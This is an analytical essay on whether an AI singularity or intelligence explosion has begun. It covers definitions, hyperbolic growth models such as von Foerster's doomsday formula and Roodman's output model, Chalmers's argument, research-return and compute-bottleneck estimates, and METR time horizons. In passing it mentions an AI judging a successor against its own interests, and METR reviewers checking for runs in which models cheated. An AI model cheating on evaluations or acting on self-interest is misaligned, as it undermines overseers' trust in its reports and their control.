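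Such an AI would not be ultraintelligent, because Good's definition covers all intellectual activities, including the thought it takes to run a household. It might still start his explosion. Much of AI research is mathematics and programming, so a superhuman mathematician might design a better AI without being able to run a household. How far the explosion went would depend on how much of the research consists of running experiments and waiting for the results, which mathematical skill does little to shorten. Vinge's sense applies only partly, since mathematicians might lose all idea of what was coming in their own field while everyone else's forecasts worked as before. Von Neumann's sense doesn't apply unless the mathematics goes on to transform daily life, and Kurzweil's doesn't apply unless people merge with the machine. Altman's does apply, because the AI would be another wonder that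 people soon took for granted.

### Marcus and the ten tasks

With so many senses available, Marcus has a point when he objects that the executives never say which one they mean. A speaker who doesn't choose can retreat to accelerating change when a critic asks for superintelligence, and go back to talking about superintelligence afterwards. Marcus therefore tries several definitions himself. The age of abundance that Musk and Diamandis promise hasn't arrived, he writes, and people have not merged with AI. But he treats Good's sense as the crux, and he tests it with ten tasks from a bet he made with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. The tasks are, in short:

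1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarize it accurately.
2. Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without making things up.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a layperson's description.
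7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, on the same terms.
10. Turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do eight of these tasks by the end of 2027. In July 2026 Marcus, who has the other side of the bet, said it could do no more than two. Whether AI can do at least the ninth task is debatable after that year's results in mathematics, depending on how much people contributed to them.

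An AI that fails even one of the ten tasks can't surpass people at every intellectual activity, as Good's definition requires, so if Marcus's count is anywhere near right, no ultraintelligent machine exists. Passing all ten would not prove that an AI was ultraintelligent, because ordinary professionals can do several of them. The list is also a poor test of whether an intelligence explosion has begun, because none of the tasks is to design a better AI, and a system could do that very well while failing at novels, films and obituaries.

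Since Marcus wrote, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has defined the singularity in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October, published in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He described it as AI drastically speeding up science and technology as a whole, so that people struggle to keep up, and said that 2026 had brought convincing evidence that it "has now begun". His evidence includes AI's contributions to famous mathematical problems, viruses that researchers designed with AI, and AI systems that operate laboratory equipment. He also said that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.

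Clark's definition is testable, but his evidence doesn't yet meet it. More code doesn't necessarily mean faster science, and he expects science in general to speed up in the coming years. He also quotes Vinge, who was writing about greater-than-human intelligence, but Clark claims only that AI outperforms the vast majority of software engineers.

The best defence of the gradual reading is that people commonly say a great change has begun long before it is complete. Historians accept that the Industrial Revolution had begun by 1800, though most of the world still farmed by hand. Altman's use of the word also has some precedent in von Neumann's remark, the oldest of the texts, which was about ordinary progress approaching a singularity. Altman claims in his essay that AI has started to help people make better AI and that this help will grow. Both claims could be true of a system that fails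 most of Marcus's ten tasks, so the tasks don't refute the gradual reading.

But this defence makes the claim partly a forecast. A month of falling output is the start of a recession only if the decline continues, which is why American economists usually announce the date a recession began many months afterwards. Likewise, today's AI-assisted research is the start of a singularity only if the loop keeps strengthening. If AI's help levelled off at the doubling or tripling of productivity that Altman's scientists reported in 2025, that year would have brought better research tools but not the start of a singularity.

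## How does a singularity differ from fast growth?

A feedback loop can run steadily, strengthen or fade, and each case gives a different growth curve. Only a strengthening loop can produce a singularity in the mathematical sense, and many strengthening loops don't. Speed alone doesn't show whether growth is heading for a singularity, because slow growth may be and very fast growth may not.

### Three curves

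Exponential growth follows the equation dx/dt = kx, where x is the quantity, dx/dt is its growth per unit of time, and k is a constant. If k is 0.1 a year, x doubles every 6.9 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.1), whether it is going from 1 to 2 or from a million to two million. Because the doubling time never changes, no date stands out from the others, and x never becomes infinite.

Hyperbolic growth follows dx/dt = kx², so the percentage growth rate is k times x and rises as x does. If k is 0.1, the rate is 10% a year when x is 1 and 80% when x is 8. Starting from x = 1, the solution is x = 10/(10 − t), where t is the number of years. x doubles at year 5, again at year 7.5 and again at year 8.75. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many fit into ten years (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10), and at year 10 the formula divides by zero.

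Logistic growth has a ceiling, L, and follows dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L). While x is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As x approaches L, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. The table compares the three curves, all starting at 1 with k = 0.1.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 100) | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.65 | 1.64 | 2 |
| 7.5 | 2.12 | 2.09 | 4 |
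| 8.75 | 2.40 | 2.37 | 8 |
| 10 | 2.72 | 2.67 | Infinite |
| 46 | 99 | 50 | No meaning |
| 80 | 2,981 | 97 | No meaning |

At year 10 the exponential and logistic curves differ by less than 2%, which is within ordinary measurement error. A good exponential fit to early data is therefore almost no evidence about whether growth has a ceiling, or how high it is.

An exponential can stay above the hyperbola until just before the singularity. With k = 1, it would reach about 8,100 in year 9, when the hyperbola would be at 10. The hyperbola would overtake it about four hours before the end of year 10. Musk's forecast of tenfold improvement a year is also exponential, so it has no singularity, even though its growth rate is more than twice as high.

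Even shrinking doubling times don't guarantee a singularity. Suppose successive doublings took 5 years, then 5/2, 5/3, 5/4 and so on. They would keep getting shorter, but their sum grows without limit, so x would never become infinite. The first two doublings take as long as the hyperbola's, so an observer would need at least a third doubling to tell the curves apart. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes a 1988 model of population and technology by the demographer Ronald Lee, in which growth keeps getting faster without reaching a singularity.

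### Why an exponential has no knee

On an ordinary graph, an exponential seems to run flat for a while and then bend sharply upwards at a "knee". The position of the knee depends on the graph's scale. If something doubles every year for ten years, from 1 to 1,024, its line on a square graph reaches a slope of 45 degrees at about year 7. If the vertical axis stops at 100 instead, the line reaches that slope at about year 4. On a logarithmic axis, where each step up multiplies the quantity by the same amount, the line is straight.

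The curve has no real bend, so feeling that we have reached one is poor evidence that the singularity has begun, as Anil Seth argued about the singularity claims of 2026. He also told Live Science that we could identify the singularity only in hindsight.

People would have the feeling on either an exponential or a hyperbolic curve, so it doesn't count for or against Musk and Altman. Some AI researchers also report being repeatedly surprised, but people who assume too long a doubling time will keep being surprised even if growth is steadily exponential.

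### Doomsday on Friday the 13th

In the journal *Science* in November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot predicted a singularity on Friday 13 November 2026, the date when the curve they had fitted to world population became infinite. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) explains their reasoning. Most people who worried about population expected food shortages to limit its growth. Von Foerster and his students argued that humans can communicate and form coalitions to solve such problems, so a larger population might grow faster.

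Their formula, as *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives it, was

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the hyperbola described above. They chose the three numbers to fit 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ, and the formula typically missed these by about 7%. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the method to predict the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30.

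They put the uncertainty in the date at 5.5 years either way, so they can't have meant the exact day seriously. Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* that the day was von Foerster's birthday. The historian Alan MacEachern notes in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* that von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character, so it is hard to know whether he intended a warning, a satire or a mathematical trick.

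For 1 July 2026, the formula gives a population of about 480 billion. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), using United Nations projections, puts the actual population at 8.30 billion, and the US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion. The formula also gives a growth rate of about 270% a year on that date, compared with the UN figure of 0.83%.

Accounts differ on when population left the curve. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) dates the departure to the 1960s, and *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* says it was evident by the late 1970s. SciTechDaily's article says population fell behind the forecast only around 1993, while the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026*, found it still ahead of the forecast in 1994.

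Most of this disagreement disappears once the growth rate and the size of the population are considered separately. According to bzh.life's *«Кінець світу» 13 листопада 2026 року не настав* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, growth peaked in 1963 at over 2% a year and had dropped below 1% by 2020. The formula predicted only about 1.55% for 1963, so the population was then growing faster than predicted. But the formula also predicted that growth would rise to 2% in 1977 and 3% in 1993, while actual growth was slowing. The population's earlier lead lasted until the 1990s, so the forecast would have seemed to be doing well, judged only by the number of people, for about thirty years after growth had stopped accelerating.

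Newsbomb's *Ο κόσμος θα τελειώσει σε δύο εβδομάδες, Παρασκευή και 13* (2026) explains that better medicine, sanitation and food production had increased the population by keeping more children alive. When more children survived, parents had fewer, especially as contraception spread and people moved to cities, so population growth slowed. Roodman cites UN figures showing that the average woman had 4.97 children in the early 1950s and 2.47 in the late 2010s. Von Foerster and his students had recommended halving the birth rate, and SciTechDaily reports that it is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

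Demographers had objected from the start. The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026) relays one of their simplest points, that a population can't double in less than the nine months it takes a baby to develop. In the formula, the doubling time is always about half the time left before doomsday, so it would have dropped below nine months in 2025. Harold Dorn wrote in *Science* in 1962 that the forecast would set a record "for the short length of time required to demonstrate its unreliability". He was nearly right about the growth rate, which peaked the following year, but the population figures took much longer than he expected to show that the forecast was wrong.

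### The date that moved

Later researchers fitted similar curves and got later dates. *Hominid evolution* (2010) matched population figures up to about 2000 with a hyperbola that became infinite around 2040. Yakovenko describes how Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette tried the dates 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000. The best-fitting exponents were 0.88, 1.01 and 1.14. A small change in the exponent can therefore move the date by twenty years, and the old population estimates are too rough to show which exponent is right.

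Yakovenko's own fit uses population figures from 10,000 BCE to 2023. He finds that population grew roughly exponentially until 3000 BCE, tripling about every three thousand years, and then began to accelerate gradually. Fast hyperbolic growth began only around 1700, which he attributes to the Industrial Revolution and fossil fuels, and it ended around 2000. If that curve were extended forwards, population would become infinite in 2030.

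He plots 1 divided by the population to detect this pattern. On this plot, a hyperbola is a straight line heading down to zero, and any slowdown appears as a bend away from that line. The line bends after 2000. He models the bend by replacing the time left until 2030, t_s − t, with √((t_s − t)² + τ²), which never reaches zero. The constant τ, 32 years in his fit, controls how wide the bend is. The modeled population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030 and then declines.

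The data support the slowdown much better than they support the peak. His replacement formula peaks in the year when the original would have become infinite, whatever the value of τ, so the date of the peak follows from his choice of formula. The UN's estimate for July 2026 is already above his maximum, though he fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower. According to IISD's *Global Population to Peak This Century*, the UN expects a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

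### Ten thousand years of output

Population may be the wrong thing to measure. In a summary of his work as a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, Roodman explains that for most of history, new ideas about farming led mainly to more people. In the last century or so, people have had fewer children but become richer, so total output has kept growing. A larger economy can also fund more innovation, which might make it grow even faster.

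Roodman therefore studied the world's total yearly output back to 10,000 BCE. In his model, simplified, the growth rate of output y is

s × y^B + δ + a random shock

where s is a constant, B measures how strongly growth rises with size, and δ mostly stands for decay. With no decay or shocks, any B above zero leads to infinity at a finite date, and the hyperbola above has a B of exactly 1. The shocks represent events such as epidemics. They matter because an early shock changes everything that follows, and Roodman gives the example of one that delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. He then looked for the values that made the recorded history most probable, judging each observation from the one before it.

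His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of output takes about two-thirds as long as the last. The model's median date for output becoming infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. Other choices of data gave medians from 2041 to 2060. The model also makes less extreme predictions for the years before output becomes infinite. *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, a colleague's analysis, reports that the model gives a 50% chance of growth of at least 30% a year by 2043.

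The eight-year error accounts for uncertainty about the numbers in the equation, but not for the possibility that the equation is wrong. The same is true of the model's estimate of a roughly 10⁻⁶⁹ probability that output never becomes infinite. Nobody could be that sure about the world economy, and physics rules out infinite output.

Recent growth also fits the 2047 date poorly. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, according to Roodman. On a smooth curve that has his value of B and reaches infinity in 2047, that doubling would have taken about 13 years, not 19. If each later doubling took two-thirds as long as the one before, output would become infinite around 2060. In the United States, output per person has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820, with no sign of the acceleration that the curve requires. Roodman replies that theory explains acceleration more easily than two centuries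 of steady growth, which could be a temporary departure from the long-run pattern.

His colleague offers a possible explanation for the steadiness. If new ideas get harder to find, the population must grow exponentially just to keep growth constant. Growth could accelerate if extra output also led to more people, as it did before families shrank. On this account, acceleration over thousands of years is consistent with steady growth since 1880.

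The other weakness is that the early figures are largely guesswork. Roodman uses error margins for world population of 25% in 1700, 75% in 1 CE and 100% in 10,000 BCE, the last of which includes a population of zero. Income is even less certain. He assumes a subsistence income of $400 a year per person for 10,000 BCE and earlier, and between 10,000 BCE and 1500 he has estimates for only two years, 1 CE and 1000. He fills the gaps by assuming that income per person rose and fell with population. Under this assumption, income falls between 1300 and 1400, though historians think that Europeans who survived the Black Death became richer.

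Roodman gave the oldest figures a third of the weight of modern ones and tested what would happen if the estimates were systematically wrong. Lowering the uncertain figures, by more than half for the earliest, moved the median date to 2050, and raising them moved it to 2043. So the date doesn't depend much on whether the early estimates are all too high or all too low. But the test leaves the early record almost as smooth as before, and that smoothness comes partly from how he filled the gaps.

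The same record also fits a history of several separate exponentials. Roodman describes a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which these have been growing side by side since the time of our ape-like ancestors. Faster ones started smaller and overtook slower ones, which produced the farming and industrial revolutions. Each has a constant doubling time, so none has a singularity on its own. Hanson extrapolated from how much each new exponential had sped up growth, and suggested that the next one might double output in a matter of days. With so few reliable observations before 1500, it's hard to tell a smooth acceleration from a few large jumps.

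### What an infinite value means

A shrinking doubling time is evidence of acceleration, even if growth later slows. Population growth accelerated in the centuries before 1960, and world output grew much faster after the Industrial Revolution than in the farming age. Measured doubling times for AI can provide the same kind of evidence.

No population or economy can be infinite, so the formula must fail at some point before the date when it gives an infinite value. Roodman takes his result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. Output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse because growth had destroyed something it depended on, such as natural resources, and his equation can't show which.

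An infinity in a formula sometimes coincides with a real change. In Yakovenko's example from physics, a measure of how certain materials respond to an electric field heads towards infinity at the temperature where they change from one state to another. Population had no such moment in 2026, because the important change had begun more than sixty years earlier.

Readers of *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, an online version of Roodman's summary, argued in a comment that models of early growth naturally stop working at some point. The population model failed, they said, because people above a certain income stopped turning economic progress into more children. A better fit to the 24 population estimates of 1960 would not have revealed this, because finding it required knowing how families behave.

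## What would an intelligence explosion require?

Whether AI will set off an intelligence explosion depends on how AI research works, so a growth curve can't answer the question. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design an even better one, but he left out most of the steps. The philosopher David Chalmers supplied them in *The Singularity* (2010).

### From human-level AI to superintelligence

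Chalmers's argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as the average human.
2. If so, AI more intelligent than any human will soon follow.
3. If so, superintelligence will soon follow that. He defines it as AI at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others. Writing in 2010, he said he would be surprised to see even human-level AI within thirty years. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000.

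He gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should manage it faster.

The second premise requires people to build the first human-level AI by a method they can easily improve, which Chalmers calls extendible. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Copying a brain in software isn't obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Machine learning is probably extendible, because researchers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer.

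The third premise relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one before, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the people who built the first. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they add up to only about 21%, however many generations follow. Chalmers thinks such diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle within the argument itself.

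These figures assume a scale on which "10% more intelligent" means something. Chalmers concedes that one could redraw any such scale, for example logarithmically, so that the argument no longer works. He offers another version that doesn't mention intelligence. It requires an ability, such as programming, that people can use to create systems with more of the same ability, and some link between that ability and others that people care about, such as scientific reasoning.

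All three premises include the condition that nothing stops the people or machines involved from using their abilities. War or a shortage of resources might stop them, but Chalmers thought the most likely obstacle was a choice not to proceed. People might ban the research, or an AI might conclude that creating a successor was against its own interests. When he asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the American government might prevent such AI, the consensus was that it would not, because another country would then build it first.

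### Why growth might slow

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he disputes the third premise, starting with Chalmers's evidence for it. Chalmers argued that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single example from the beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He adds that Chalmers confuses intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have done his work.

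The version of the argument based on programming ability avoids the second criticism but not the first, because one early success can't show that returns will hold up for 49 generations.

Thorstad also points out how much growth the argument requires. In a model from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence has doubled after 7.5 months, grown a thousandfold after 17.9 months and become infinite at 18. Thorstad thinks such a claim is initially so improbable that only very strong evidence could make it credible. That seems right for growth that continues until machines are as far beyond us in intelligence as we are beyond mice. A burst of faster AI research that ended after a few doublings would be less extraordinary, though it might fall short of Good's prediction that human intelligence would be left "far behind".

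His next objection is that good ideas become harder to find, and replacing human researchers with AI does not make the remaining ones easier to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) yielded more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive.

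Yet the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling over those four decades, because companies put far more money and people into the work. AI that improves AI would also add to the research effort, since better software lets the same computers do more research. The growing difficulty of finding new ideas would prevent an explosion only if it grew faster than the effort.

Thorstad also doubts that intelligence grows as fast as computing power. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess ratings, weather prediction and other measures.

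The chess example is weaker than it looks, because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so a steady rise in rating is exponential growth in the odds. Chalmers raised this problem of scale, and neither side can settle the matter by choosing a scale that favors its view.

Growth must eventually reach physical limits, if only because energy and materials run out. Chalmers accepts this, but sees little reason to think that human brains are anywhere near those limits.

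### When progress speeds up

Economists avoid the problem of measuring intelligence by asking how much research AI can do on a given set of computers, here called software quality. The number of times software quality doubles each time cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles is r. If doubling the effort doubles the quality, r is 1, and if it quadruples the quality, r is 2.

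Suppose AI does all the research and the number of computers stays fixed. After each doubling of quality, the AI does research twice as fast, but the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last one, because ideas are harder to find. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/r) ÷ 2.

If r is 1.5, that factor is 1.59 ÷ 2, or about 0.79, so each doubling takes 79% as long as the one before. If r is 0.7, the factor is 2.69 ÷ 2, or about 1.35, and each doubling takes 35% longer. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months.

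| Time taken (months) | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second doubling | 9.5 | 12 | 16 |
| Third doubling | 7.6 | 12 | 22 |
| Tenth doubling | 1.5 | 12 | 174 |
| All ten doublings | 52 | 120 | 642 |

If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 12 months, each later doubling takes 0.794 times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take 12 ÷ (1 − 0.794), or about 58 months, at which point the model gives an infinite value. If r is 0.7, progress slows but never stops, and software still becomes a thousand times better after about 53 years.

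The same result follows from two equations. If A is software quality and E is cumulative effort, both starting at 1, then A = E^r. Because AI does all the research, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to quality, so dE/dt = cA, where c is a constant. Together these give

dA/dt = rcA^(2 − 1/r)

Dividing by A gives a percentage growth rate of rcA^(1 − 1/r). This rate rises with A if r is above 1, stays constant if r is 1, and falls if r is below 1.

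The model assumes that r never changes, that software can improve forever, and that two AI researchers always achieve twice as much as one. If researchers sometimes duplicate each other's work, an r of 1 can still mark the boundary between speeding up and slowing down, but the doublings shorten more gradually when r is above 1. The model also leaves out the time experiments take. Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that even an unlimited number of brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish.

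### How large is r?

Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research institute Epoch AI, estimated r in three fields: computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which AI learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by the number of published papers and compared it with how quickly software had become more efficient. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but the uncertainty ranges were wide and extended below 1.

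They also estimated r from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. Each year, the company's spending on computing had grown about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models had roughly tripled. If computing counts as two-thirds of the research effort, effort doubled about 1.66 times a year and efficiency 1.59 times, so r is about 0.96.

Both methods have serious flaws. A count of papers on language leaves out ideas from computer vision that language models benefit from, and OpenAI's staff numbers leave out the academics whose work the company uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than the companies have, so including it would lower the estimated growth in effort and raise r. The efficiency figure is also an average over several years, so it might not show a recent acceleration.

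*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives a newer estimate that is also close to the boundary. It puts the returns to efficiency, which correspond to r, at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. In the worked example, an r of 1.07 would make each doubling take 96% as long as the last, and the model would reach infinity after more than 22 years. With an r of 2.52 it would get there in just under three years, and with an r of 0.45 each doubling would take more than twice as long as the last. The 95% interval doesn't rule out any of these outcomes.

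More data of the same kind may not help much, because estimates of how fast efficiency is improving differ by a factor of ten. An r slightly above 1 would also mean something very different from Bostrom's 18 months, though both are explosions in the mathematical sense.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes computing power. If smarter researchers can't make up for a shortage of computing power, AI that works a thousand times as fast as humans may spend most of its time waiting for computers.

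Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on companies' past spending to estimate the elasticity of substitution, which measures how far companies switch between researchers and computing power when their relative prices change. If it is above 1, researchers can largely make up for missing computing power, perhaps by designing better small experiments. If it is below 1, adding researchers eventually stops helping. An explosion would then require ideas to become so much easier to find as software improves that a fixed number of human researchers could set it off without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

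They had 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, from 2014 to 2024. The elasticity was 2.58, well above 1, when they measured computing power directly, but −0.10 when they measured how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

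The two results differ because computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers, while the largest models grew so quickly that experiments at that scale became more expensive. Companies bought far more computing power per employee, which looks like substituting computing power for researchers. But they also spent a growing share of their money on large experiments, even though the price of those experiments was rising faster than wages, which suggests that the experiments were essential.

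Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu lacked figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes in advance the number of large experiments a company could run, so they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong.

Even an elasticity of exactly 1 would make an explosion much less likely. Extra researchers would always help, but Ho and Whitfill calculate that with computing power fixed, the effective value of r would fall to a third of its original value. All their estimates would then be below 1, and the one based on OpenAI would fall from 0.96 to about 0.32. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and seeing how much each group discovers, but almost no one outside the leading companies could afford to test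 ideas at the scale of the largest models.

AI could still progress a great deal with limited computing power. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a standard economic formula in which researchers and computing power are moderately hard to substitute for each other. Under that formula, unlimited superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30 times. This limit rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense, but AI companies would still make a year's progress in 12 days.

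Some people who doubt the intelligence explosion still expect rapid change. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who used to work on forecasts at Epoch AI, find such an explosion implausible, but they expect the economy eventually to double every year or two, according to the listing for their podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

### When AI does 90% of the work

Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI can do the tasks that fill 90 of them. If AI does those tasks ten times as fast, the project takes 19 days, so research is about five times as fast. Even if AI does them instantly, the project still takes ten days. Thorstad uses this kind of arithmetic, borrowed from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, to argue that a single bottleneck is enough to slow an explosion.

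A limit of ten assumes that every project needs its tasks in fixed proportions. But a team with unlimited programming might try many versions of an idea and spend less human judgement on each. Tadepalli allows for this. In his model, the most that AI can speed up research is

1 ÷ (1 − a)^(1/(1 − s))

where a is the share of tasks that AI can do, and s measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. If a is 0.9 and s is 0, the limit is ten, as before. If s is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit is about 370. Getting close to it would take an enormous amount of AI labour. In his model, AI equivalent to a thousand times the human staff would speed up research only about 200 times.

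The limit also rises as AI takes over more tasks. Increasing AI's share of tasks from 90% to 95% doubles the limit if s is 0 and raises it almost sixfold if s is 0.61. An explosion therefore doesn't require AI to do all the research, as long as AI keeps taking over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

Tadepalli turns this into a second condition. Each doubling of cumulative research must more than double the limit set by human tasks, as well as the amount of AI labour. He argues that more labour can't replace missing abilities, because no number of first-year students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. New abilities alone aren't enough either, since they spread the same AI labour over more tasks.

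For the second condition, he estimates 3.45 doublings of the limit for each doubling of research, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He bases this on how quickly the tasks that AI can complete are getting longer. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations. The result depended heavily on how fast efficiency improved. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

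Tadepalli's model covers only whether AI can replace human thinking, so the 49% is not a forecast that an explosion is about as likely as not. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and for training new models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) lists both as possible bottlenecks.

People also disagree about whether AI will take over the hardest research tasks at all. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* describes today's AI as improving across many tasks without becoming superhuman in narrow ones, which would give people much better tools but leave them with largely the same constraints. One reader replied that forecasts of very fast progress already assume AI that beats people at the whole job of AI research, which clarifies the forecasts but doesn't establish that such AI is coming.

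### Models that stop learning

A human researcher who spends six months on a project learns which approaches fail and which colleagues to ask. A language model's weights are fixed, so it is more like Bostrom's recruit, always on the first day of the job. It can read notes from earlier work, but notes rarely capture everything an experienced researcher has learned. One reader of Ho and Whitfill's article thought studying barriers like this one would be more useful than running the experiments they propose.

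Companies can get around the problem by training each new model on records of the previous one's work, so that the learning happens between models. But if each doubling of software quality needs a new three-month training run, no doubling can take less than three months. In the worked example with r at 1.5, the seventh doubling reaches that limit. More efficient software might shorten the training too, but not the time it takes to collect results from the physical world.

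Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, goes further and argues that large language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. In Chalmers's terms, they would not be an extendible method. If LeCun is right, the argument's first premise won't come true until researchers invent a different kind of AI, though language models might help them do it.

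## Is AI progress speeding up?

The argument for an intelligence explosion requires that better AI make it easier to build still better AI. If it does, AI's abilities should double in less and less time. AI could be highly capable and improving fast without this happening. Checking whether it is happening requires a scale on which a doubling is meaningful. The best-known such scale comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

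### How METR builds a time horizon

METR measures the length of task that a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can score automatically. The suite it used for most of 2026 has 228.
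2. It pays experts to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. The model attempts each task six times as an agent, with tools. Reviewers then look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time.
5. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half.

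The curve has the form

P = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^b)

where P is the chance of success, t the human time, h the 50% horizon and b the steepness of the curve. If b is 1 and h is 16 hours, the model has a 94% chance on a one-hour task, 80% on a four-hour task and 33% on a 32-hour task.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between tasks at the horizon, rather than being 50% for each one. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

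### From minutes to a working week

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | At least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

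The figures for GPT-4, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR (2026), which re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a larger task suite in January. The new suite raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by more than half. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme shapes, which lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. If horizons double every four months, a 20% cut is equivalent to little more than a month of progress.

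The doubling time depends on the period measured. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), put it at about seven months since 2019. The January estimates were 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The March correction hardly changed the trend. Dror Poleg's dashboard, which uses METR's results file, shows 188 days overall and 129 since 2023.

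So progress sped up, probably in 2024. The 196-day figure understates the change because it averages the slow early years with the fast later ones. For much of 2026, METR's suite could not measure whether progress had kept speeding up since then.

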